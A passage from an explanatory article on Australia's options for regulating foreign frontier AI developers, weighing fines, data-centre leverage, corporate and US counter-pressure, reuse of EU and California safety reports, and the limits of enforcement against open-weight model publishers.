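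Larger demands are riskier. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would come to US$600 million, as much as Larkfield earns in Australia in a year and a half, so the company might prefer to leave. A rule that delayed its launch everywhere would also cost Larkfield too much, so it would release the model later in Australia than elsewhere. Australian hospitals and banks would then have to defend themselves against attackers using newer models.

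Albanese thinks Australia also has leverage because AI companies need land and energy for data centres. "That means we can set the terms," he said in July. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, which means attracting the computers that train models. A company with a billion-dollar data centre near Sydney can't leave as easily as one that only sells subscriptions there.

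Companies have leverage over governments too. Anthropic has reportedly warned that its planned investments depend on clarity about copyright and its legal obligations, according to Computer Weekly's *Australia launches Office of AI to drive world-first national framework* (2026). A government that badly wants the data centre may hesitate to punish its owner. Washington could also object. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) noted that the breach had drawn attention to technology relations between the two countries. The White House has already shown it can interrupt British testing with a request to the companies.

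Australia would have a better chance if it asked developers for what they already do elsewhere. Larkfield has to write a risk report for the EU and a safety framework for California, so sending both to Canberra would take very little extra work. Australia could add the duties it needs most, such as a short deadline for reporting an attack on an Australian system. Other countries might then copy them. Albanese points out that more than 20 nations have followed, or are following, Australia's age limit for social media.

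These powers would have little effect on a foreign developer that publishes open weights and has no business in Australia. The regulator could fine the developer but would have little means of collecting the money, and Australians could keep downloading the model. The regulator would have more success with local companies that build products on such models, because they have Australian bank accounts and want to keep their customers.
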